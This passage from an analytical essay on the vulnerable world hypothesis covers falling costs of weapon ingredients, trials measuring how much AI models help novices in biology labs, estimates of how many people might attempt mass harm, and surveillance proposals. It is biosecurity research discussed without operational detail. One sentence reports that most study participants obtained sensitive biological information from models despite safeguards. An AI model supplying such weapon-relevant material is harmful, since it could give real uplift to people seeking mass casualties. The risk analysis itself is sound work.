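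The bombs also became cheap for a government that already had the factories. Nielsen cites a Brookings Institution estimate of $4.9 million, in 1996 dollars, for a B83, an American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes. The estimate includes research and testing but not the cost of keeping the bomb in service. This works out to about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, roughly a sixth of what the same energy would cost as electricity.

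Nobody else could have obtained a B83 for $4.9 million, however, because that price depended on reactors, processing plants and laboratories that the United States had spent decades building. A newcomer would have to pay for those first. The average cost of a bomb can therefore fall a long way while the first one remains too expensive for anyone but states. Fissile material is still the main obstacle, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts its distribution. Easier access to knowledge has made little difference without that material.

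### Reading and writing DNA

Some prices in biology have fallen sharply, most steeply for sequencing, which means reading DNA. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reproduces the US National Human Genome Research Institute's series, which shows the cost of sequencing a human genome falling from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. In 2008 alone it fell by three-quarters, as laboratories adopted machines that read many fragments of DNA at once. Company prices for 2026 are in the same range or lower. Illumina lists a complete process, including analysis, at $395 per genome, and Ultima Genomics ran a workshop called *Redefining high-throughput sequencing - beyond the $80 genome* (2026).

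These are prices per genome, and the equipment is still expensive. The machines that Ultima Genomics (2026) announced in February start at $850,000, which laboratories spread over tens of thousands of genomes a year. NHGRI says its series also excludes quality control, the management of individual projects and most of the analysis, which take a good deal of skilled work.

Sequencing means reading an organism's DNA. Making an organism from a written sequence requires synthesis, or writing DNA, and the price of synthesis has fallen much more slowly than that of sequencing. The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson (2022) published price data he had collected since 2000, largely by telephoning people in the industry. The table combines his synthesis figures with the institute's sequencing figures.

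| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a human genome | $95 million (2001) | $500 (2022) | 190,000-fold |
| Synthetic genes, per base (one "letter" of DNA) | $4 (2003) | $0.02 (2017) | 200-fold |
| Short DNA strands, per base | $0.15 (2003) | $0.05 (2017) | 3-fold |

An order for 10,000 bases of synthetic genes would have cost $40,000 in 2003 and $200 in 2017. Later prices are less clear. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* gives 10 to 30 euro cents per base, several times Carlson's 2017 figure, and notes that prices vary by seller and sequence complexity. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson reports that short strands made in very small volumes may cost a tenth of a cent per base or much less, but that reliable data are hard to find.

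Carlson warns that the price of synthetic DNA may not keep falling. Many companies sold it for less than it cost them to make and went bankrupt, so the survivors might raise their prices. He attributes their difficulties to the fact that a customer with a final sequence needs only one copy, because living cells can make the rest. This also means that an attacker would spend little on DNA, so lower prices would not change much.

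Equipment matters less for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because customers can order DNA from a company without owning a synthesizer, although the company may refuse the order. Much of the knowledge is in published papers. Skill has not become easier to acquire in the same way, which is the main reason Kelly doubts that a lone scientist could make a lethal germ. The scientist would have to test the germ repeatedly, without help and without being killed by it.

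### The price of AI capability

AI could make the necessary knowledge easier to acquire, and perhaps some of the skill, though only trials with real people can establish by how much. The price of using AI is easier to measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming by multiplying the amount of text each model processed by the model's price per unit of text. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) found about the same rate. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but that estimate did not account for newer models that produce far more text before they answer.

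The best models have not become cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running them on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because they are larger and reason at greater length. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of AI-generated text has fallen 600-fold since 2020, but with almost no steady decline for the leading companies' top models. A new capability therefore tends to be expensive when it first appears and cheap soon afterwards. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it. At the fastest rate of price decline, it would cost $500 two years later. Real tasks may become cheaper more slowly, because small, cheap models often do better on tests than in use.

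Access has changed as well as price. Companies that run their own models can monitor users and turn some away, but they cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* gave an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and warns that releasing a dangerous open-weight model cannot be undone. If a closed model gained a dangerous skill, governments might have only months before people everywhere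 could make unsupervised use of an open-weight model with the same skill.

### Why a cheap ingredient does not make a cheap catastrophe

None of these figures is the price of killing a large number of people, and all but one are prices of ingredients for an attack. The exception, and perhaps the closest, is Epoch AI's finding that an open-weight model could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but those attacks endanger computers rather than lives.

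Suppose an attack requires four things that cost $250,000 each. Even if one of them becomes free, the total falls only from $1 million to $750,000. Making one step easier also has a limited effect on the chance of success. If an attacker has to complete four independent steps and has a 10 per cent chance at each, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Making one step certain raises that to one in 1,000, because the other three are as hard as before.

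This is why AI could matter more than cheap DNA. Synthesis companies make one step easier, whereas an AI model might give useful advice on all four. Raising the chance of success at each step from 10 to 50 per cent would make overall success 625 times as likely, even though each step would still fail half the time. A falling price per answer does not show whether AI can help this much with practical work.

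The same reasoning explains how a weapon can suddenly become accessible. If only one of the four obstacles remains, an invention that removes it would put the weapon within reach. Nuclear weapons are close to that position, because preventing their spread depends so heavily on the scarcity of fissile material. For engineered germs, much more depends on skill, which has no published price. The closest available measure is how far untrained people get in a laboratory.

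## How much AI helps an untrained person

"Uplift" is how much a tool increases a person's ability beyond what their existing resources allow. An AI model gives a beginner uplift in biology only if they get further with it than with search engines, textbooks and videos. By early 2025, models did so well on written tests that there was reason to expect a great deal of uplift. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

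### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized controlled trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test how much AI helps novices in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and AI models. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that screen for dangerous requests were switched off, so the trial measured how much the models could help a beginner, not how well the companies' safeguards worked.

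Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from a written genetic sequence. The organizers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

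The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three, as did four of the 77 who also had AI. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The organizers planned the trial assuming that AI would roughly double the success rate. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong track records of prediction, had expected the rate to more than double.

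| Success rate | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, organizers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks, forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks, actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

So few people succeeded that the main result is very uncertain. It is consistent with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison substantially. The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. A standard calculation from the two success rates puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 percentage points, less than half the 15 points the forecasters expected.

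The secondary results slightly favour AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Its clearest gain was in growing cells, which its members also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more of the AI group completed every step except the last one in DNA assembly. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They added this analysis because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to measure.

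Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, do the tasks in full and combine them, but could take longer than eight weeks, get help from other people and practise using AI. METR, whose staff helped run the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. It also warns that trials like this may understate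 what a model makes possible, because many people are slow to learn to use one, and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around it.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the result to confirm that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to pass on in writing. If that were the only barrier, better models would change little, since they would only provide better text.

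Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give reason to doubt this. With colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and at RAND, they reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on DNA assembly because part of that task requires no manual skill. Before starting bench work, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, the kind of problem a model ought to help with.

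Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used an incorrect combination of DNA in their final attempt, and another four used a method that could not work. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the hands-on step, 12 did, or 41 per cent. The original analysis suggested that nearly everyone had chosen the right materials, because 56 of the 60 had requested them, so it looked as though about four in five had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

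Many of the failures therefore began with a wrong decision rather than poor manual technique, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that they handled badly written questions much worse. Beginners often write such questions because they do not know which details matter.

The 41 per cent figure is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. Nobody can know how the other participants would have done with the right approach. More than half of the 29 who chose one still failed, so manual skill clearly matters. If all 77 people in the AI group had started correctly and 41 per cent had succeeded, there would have been about 32 successes instead of 12, all of them in just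 one of the three core tasks.

Nobody has rerun the trial with 2026 models. A model that answers correctly when a researcher tests it may still be little help to a beginner who asks the wrong question or misreads the reply. It is reasonable to expect newer models to help more, given what went wrong in 2025, but the reanalysis does not measure how much more.

### How long practical skill takes to learn

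The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly about what the term covers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who also write for SecureBio, object that people use it for everything from handling a pipette to a senior scientist's intuition. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a written procedure reliably or to recognize common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

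They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easiest skills in this range, which very many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-school pupils, enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year.

Their timings come from working scientists' experience rather than measurement, but the Active Site trial partly supports them. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. The organizers expected this to be difficult, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with the internet alone. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expected.

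The argument is weaker when applied to the vulnerable world hypothesis. The simplest route to misuse may not cause anything close to devastation in Bostrom's sense. Someone trying to make a pathogen worse than any found in nature would be doing new research and would repeatedly run into failures that no manual describes. Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement needed to handle such failures is a real barrier. How much protection it gives depends on whether a catastrophic pathogen would require original research or only a known procedure, and no trial with beginners has tested that.

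### Tests on a computer

Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of difficult biology problems, using models about as old as those in the Active Site trial. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Experts using the internet but no AI had also done four of the sets, and the beginners with AI did better than the experts on three.

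This comparison somewhat favours the beginners, because they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written and multiple-choice tests, although each answered many questions. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that the beginners' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent with AI, so they were still usually wrong.

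The models often scored higher on their own than the beginners who were using them. Beginners evidently lose some of the useful information in a model's answers because they cannot judge those answers. This may help explain why models of the same generation helped so much on written problems and so little in the laboratory. Participants in the laboratory trial had to work out for themselves what to ask, whereas a written test provides the question. Nearly 90 per cent of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models, despite the safeguards.

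Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. The score may be a little harsh, since a laboratory's own choice is not always the only good one. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had knowledge they had failed to use. A beginner, unlike a trained biologist, usually could not supply such a hint.

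The UK's AI Security Institute has found a similar pattern. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the institute found that leading models exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. The same models struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

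Some developers of specialized biological AI tools, such as programs that design new molecules, withhold details of how the tools work to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test, built with SecureBio, of whether a general-purpose coding agent can re-create such a tool from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this. If they do, withholding details will give less protection, and people who could never have written the software themselves might be able to get it.

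Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. The user does not need to know how to do the work. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, dealt with several breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner notes that the study does not show beginners could do anything dangerous with such a system. For now, AutoDNA moves the expertise from the user to the staff, who could notice a suspicious request.

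### What officials and experts fear

On 13 October 2026, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned about the misuse of AI for biological weapons in his annual speech. Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026) reports that this is the misuse of AI that worries him most, although it has not happened yet. He also announced a new centre to assess threats from AI, and said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes his concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments do not put effective guardrails in place.

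McCallum has access to secret intelligence, so his warning deserves attention even without published evidence. But he has said publicly that terrorists want help from AI with conventional attacks and that AI might one day help them with biological ones, and neither claim contradicts the Active Site result.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin also cites, considers well-resourced groups and states the more immediate concern. She thinks AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" rather than replacing it. She also thinks information is only one part of the problem, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery are still major barriers. The computer tests fit her account fairly well, because they suggest that a model is most useful to someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If she is right, AI may for now add more to the danger from governments and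 organized groups than to the danger from lone individuals, which would weaken the case for watching everybody.

There is little public evidence of actual misuse. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic flagged five instances between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. The company did not claim that these users intended harm. Five is a small number for a widely used product, but it covers only the cases Anthropic noticed and chose to report, and excludes any use of open-weight models.

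### How many people could do it

The vulnerable world argument depends on how many people could succeed, so the experiments' success rates have to be converted into numbers of people. Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon implies at least 8,000 people worldwide. If all 8,000 had a stocked laboratory for eight weeks and did as well as the trial's participants, of whom about 6 per cent completed the core tasks, about 470 would succeed. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, the number would rise to about 660.

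The difference between 470 and 660 hardly matters when a single success is enough for devastation. If a willing person only had to complete the core tasks to produce a catastrophic pathogen, the world would already be in extreme danger without AI. So if Bostrom's guess is anywhere near correct, much of the protection must come from obstacles that the trial left out, including obtaining the materials and equipment, producing something far more dangerous than a practice virus, and spreading it. The participants were also probably better suited to the work than a random member of the public, since they were volunteers from the Boston area and half of them were studying or trained in biological subjects.

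Small gains could still compound over the steps of a project. If AI made each of four independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, overall success would be about four times as likely. At 2.6 times per step, the top of the estimated range, it would be about 46 times as likely. The trial shows little sign of such compounding, since Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core sequence was only about a 1.3-fold gain, with wide uncertainty. But they tested models from mid-2025 and only the laboratory part of the work.

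Trained people are a much smaller group, and they start much closer to success. If one person in a million were willing to use such a weapon, ten years of American biology graduates would include only one or two of them. This has partly protected the world so far, since almost everyone with the skill lacks the motive. Uplift for beginners would weaken that protection by giving the skill to the thousands of other willing people. Uplift for experts would make each of them more dangerous while leaving the number of people who are both willing and able about the same, and no comparable trial has tested it. METR wants such trials but expects them to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

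As more people become able to do dangerous work, more people can also cause harm by mistake. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI is increasing the number of people who attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that work at the edges of the usual safety rules. Most of them mean well, so counting only people who intend to kill would leave them out.

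## How many people would use such means

The second premise of the argument against many independent states is that some people would use a cheap weapon of mass harm. The danger these people pose depends on how many of them there are, how many can get the weapon, and how often they succeed.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

The expected number of successful attacks, λ (lambda), is the population multiplied by the share of people with access to a weapon, the share of those people who would use it, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attackers act independently and each has only a small chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718.

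Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. Even if only 1 per cent of them could obtain a weapon and only 1 per cent of those succeeded, the expected number of successes, λ, would be 0.8, and the chance of at least one success would be 55 per cent. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, each person's chance of both obtaining a weapon and succeeding with it would have to be about one in 800,000.

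The calculation has to cover some period, because even a small yearly risk adds up. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives even odds of disaster within about 69 years. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used such a model to estimate how long a civilization lasts once thousands or millions of its members could end it. He drew on PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, for the biotechnology part of the model. Even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society, he calculated a median survival time of decades to centuries. After 80 times the median, only one civilization in 10^24 would remain, because the number of survivors halves with each median period. Sotos suggests that this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

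His result is only as reliable as the guess about motives. In a model like this, if willing people are ten times rarer, civilization lasts ten times longer. The extreme long-run figure also depends on the risk never falling. If the yearly risk began at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18 per cent.

The same formula applies to people who mean no harm. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagined that 500 people out of 10 billion had a "doomsday button" and that each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. On average, there would be five presses per decade, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99 per cent. Bostrom describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". If many well-meaning people can each publish a weapon design, and each judges separately whether that would be wise, one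 person's misjudgement is enough to make the design public.

Attackers may not act independently. Bostrom expects that after one such nuclear attack, the idea would occur to many more people. Imitation matters more for weapons that would have to destroy hundreds of cities to devastate civilization than for a germ that would need to be released only once.

### Where "one in a million" comes from

Bostrom's figure is a judgement. He compares the people he has in mind to malicious hackers, some of whom attack whole cities' computer systems for ransom, ideology or curiosity, but he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

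The record of lone attackers allows only a crude check. Hamm and Spaaij counted 45 from 2001 to 2013, or about one American in seven million. Most of those attackers had particular enemies and no wish to devastate civilization, so the figure may be too high. But it leaves out everyone who would act only if mass killing were easy, so it may also be far too low. The true share could plausibly be one in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide. If anybody could use the weapon and one success were enough to cause disaster, 80 willing people would be as dangerous as 8,000. If only one willing person in 10,000 got the weapon and succeeded, the chance of disaster would be 55 per cent with 8,000 willing people and below 1 per cent with 80.

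The share must also depend on the weapon. Bostrom gives his figure while discussing people who would each destroy a city. Someone willing to do that for ransom or revenge might refuse to release a germ that could kill billions of people, including their own family. One in a million may therefore be a reasonable guess for "easy nukes" but much too high for such a germ.

### Willing people without the skill

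So far the calculation has treated willingness and skill as unrelated. Suppose a million people have the training a weapon requires, and one in a million of them would use it. The expected number of willing and able people is then one, and the chance that at least one exists is 63 per cent. If willingness is ten times rarer among trained people, perhaps because they have more to lose, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent.

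The motive to cause mass harm could also be more common among trained people than among others. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres notes that the members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, were most often well-educated men good with technology. A determined person can also spend years learning a skill in order to misuse it. If the motive were ten times more common among trained people, at least one person would almost certainly be both willing and able to cause such harm.

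Any protection that comes from people lacking the skill to use a weapon shrinks as the weapon becomes easier to use. If only one person in 8,000 is capable of using it, those few may be much more peaceful than average, but this becomes impossible once the capable group includes nearly everybody.

### When a team has to agree

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that the need for accomplices is a stronger protection. They think it is currently much harder for one person to end civilization than for a group of several or more people, and in most cases the whole group would have to share the motive. Depression, delusion or a private theory can lead one person to want everybody dead, but a group needs a common belief, and few ideologies would lead a group to want this.

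People with rare beliefs seek each other out rather than recruiting at random, so five people who share a one-in-a-million motive are far more likely to form a team than the one in 10^30 chance that random selection would give. If all 8,000 willing people sorted themselves into teams of five, there would be 1,600 teams, and with a 1 per cent chance of success per team, at least one success would be practically certain. If only one in a hundred of them found a team, there would be 16 teams and about a 15 per cent chance of at least one success.

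Recruiting also risks exposing a plot. If a founder approached four people and each had a one in five chance of going to the police, the team would form undetected only 41 per cent of the time. A founder can reduce this risk by lying to recruits about the purpose of the work, or by hiring strangers for separate tasks. An AI model that could do the recruits' work would remove the need for them.

The risk depends on the actors' resources as well as their number. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) summarizes a model by Sandberg and Nelson of the steps a bioterrorist would have to complete, from having the idea and testing it to evading capture and reaching global scale. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that most of the present risk comes from a few powerful actors, even though weak ones are far more numerous. In an invented example with five steps, 8,000 amateurs with a 10 per cent chance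 at each step would produce 0.08 expected successes, while a single well-equipped group with an 80 per cent chance at each would produce 0.33. If the work became easier and the amateurs' chance rose to 50 per cent per step, they would produce 250 expected successes, far more than the group.

### What halving the number would achieve

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from individual-level vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because he is so uncertain about future weapons.

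Let R be the number of people in the residual and *n* the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization. Bostrom spreads his uncertainty about *n* roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so he considers *n* about as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

An individual-level vulnerability exists only if the residual, of size R, includes enough people to cause devastation. The number needed, *n*, must therefore lie between 1 and R, a range of K orders of magnitude if R is 10^K. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if *n* lies between R/2 and R, which is always log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, orders of magnitude. If *n* is equally likely to fall anywhere in the full range on a logarithmic scale, halving the residual removes about 0.30/K of the risk.

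This reduces the risk by 10 per cent if the residual is 1,000 people (K = 3) and by 5 per cent if it is a million (K = 6). For 8,000 people (K = 3.9), the reduction is just under 8 per cent. Even persuading nine-tenths of those 8,000 to give up the idea would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

The derivation assumes that everyone in the residual attacks and succeeds. This assumption is reasonable for an extremely easy weapon but gives the wrong answer for a difficult one. The table shows the effect of halving the residual when most attempts fail but one success is enough for devastation.

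| Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving the residual | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Changing motives achieves little once devastation is almost certain. But while a successful attack is still unlikely, halving the number of people willing to attempt one removes nearly half the risk. It also doubles the expected wait for the first success, which could give defenders time to prepare. Bostrom's low estimate is therefore a poor guide to the value of dissuading attackers today, when such weapons are still hard to make.

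### Who has wanted to destroy the world

Torres has tried to identify such people by asking who would press a button that killed everyone. The person would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This rules out most terrorists. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted to unite Ireland, and killing everyone would have defeated that aim. It also rules out most governments, because they want to keep ruling.

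The people who might use such means have little in common. Eric Harris, one of the two students who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children. Torres thinks Harris would plausibly have pressed a button that killed everyone, and Lee would probably have pressed one that sterilized everyone. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group, proposed exterminating humanity with a virus that infects only humans. Some religious groups have wanted to destroy the world, and others have killed themselves, as 39 members of Heaven's Gate did in 1997. Torres found no notable group that aimed to do both.

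These cases show that such people exist, but not how common they are. Simon Knutsson objected that Torres's list of people who have expressed a wish to kill everyone leaves out those who keep the wish to themselves. The list may also include people who would never have acted. Harris killed people, but nobody can know whether he would have killed everyone.

Religious belief is an even poorer guide. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Hardly any of them tried to hasten the end of the world. Even armed groups that preach the apocalypse may do so mainly to attract recruits or keep members. FJehn cites interviews that cast doubt on whether Aum Shinrikyo, the usual example, wanted human extinction.

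The button test is also too strict for the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it counts only people who are willing to die with everyone else. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Success at any of the first three could reach Bostrom's threshold, and none of them requires a wish to die. The test would leave out Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to end industrial society but not the human species. It would also leave out RISE, a group that Kallenborn and Ackerman say meant to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members.

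Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. They find three ideologies most plausible as motives for a group: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and a world without people would contain no human suffering. In 2023 they knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted this view. In 2025 an attacker bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn attributes the attack to "efilism", a related ideology that opposes having children, and notes that its followers have so far used only conventional weapons.

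Kallenborn and Ackerman nevertheless conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity or civilization in the near to medium term, mainly because a direct attack would take far more expertise and resources than a typical terrorist group has, even with a state's support. They add that AI and other advances may lower this barrier considerably. Their conclusion counts against the premise that the means are easy to obtain, but their view of motives supports the premise that somebody would use them. They also set a higher threshold than Bostrom, so an attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity might not meet their definition of success.

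### Whether repression creates attackers

Bostrom treats the residual mostly as a fixed feature of human variety. Ćirković objects that its membership changes and that politics helps determine who joins. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members. Some victims and bystanders adopt the regime's contempt for life, while others lose faith in humanity. If he is right, a government that watched everyone to stop attackers could produce more of them, then use their attacks to justify more surveillance.

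He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death. Years later, as an astrophysicist at a secret military base, she invites an alien civilization to invade Earth.

Apart from the novel, Ćirković relies on works of political theory about the morbid side of totalitarian movements. He offers no data on how often people living under such regimes come to want mass destruction, and he calls for further research. The novel contains a counterexample, since Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who came to the same cause through radical environmentalism. Most of the individuals Torres discusses were also Americans, but this is only weak evidence against Ćirković, because English-language sources cover American crimes best and totalitarian governments can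 conceal crimes in their countries. His claim is also hard to refute because he defines totalitarianism to include ideologies as well as regimes, so a follower of such an ideology in a democracy would count in his favour.

There is slight, indirect evidence that rising authoritarianism could increase extremism. FJehn cites research using British election data that suggests extremism may grow when people feel threatened, and lists rising authoritarianism among the possible threats. But holding extreme political opinions is very far from wanting to destroy civilization.

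The other half of the circle, in which an attack leads to authoritarian control, is easier to believe. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how governments might adopt total surveillance after a major attack out of genuine concern for security, and how authoritarians might later take it over. They also note that the Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933 to secure exclusive control of Germany.

Even if repression does create attackers, surveillance could still reduce the danger on balance. If it stopped half of all attacks, doubling the number of willing people would cancel the benefit, but if it stopped 99 per cent, the number would have to rise a hundredfold. Bostrom reasons that halving the number of willing people would make little difference if a weapon were easy enough to use, and the same applies to doubling it. Ćirković's effect would do the most harm where the weapon was still hard to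 use and surveillance caught few of the people trying to make it.

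## What preventive policing would involve and what it could detect

Bostrom thinks preventive policing that made full use of today's technology could already let a state contain much of the range of individual-level vulnerabilities. Its success would depend largely on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. Setting off an "easy nuke" might take minutes and would look like household repair until the last moment. Growing a pathogen takes far longer, but much of the work looks like ordinary medical research.

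### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with an imagined system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Officers make arrests only in the few cases where someone ignores repeated warnings. People may take off the tag only in places with other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

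The Orwellian names are deliberate. The system has some protections, such as blurring intimate body parts and hiding faces until investigators need them, and software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Encryption would not hide a plotter's messages, because the cameras would see the keyboard and the screen. In another version, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the original if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

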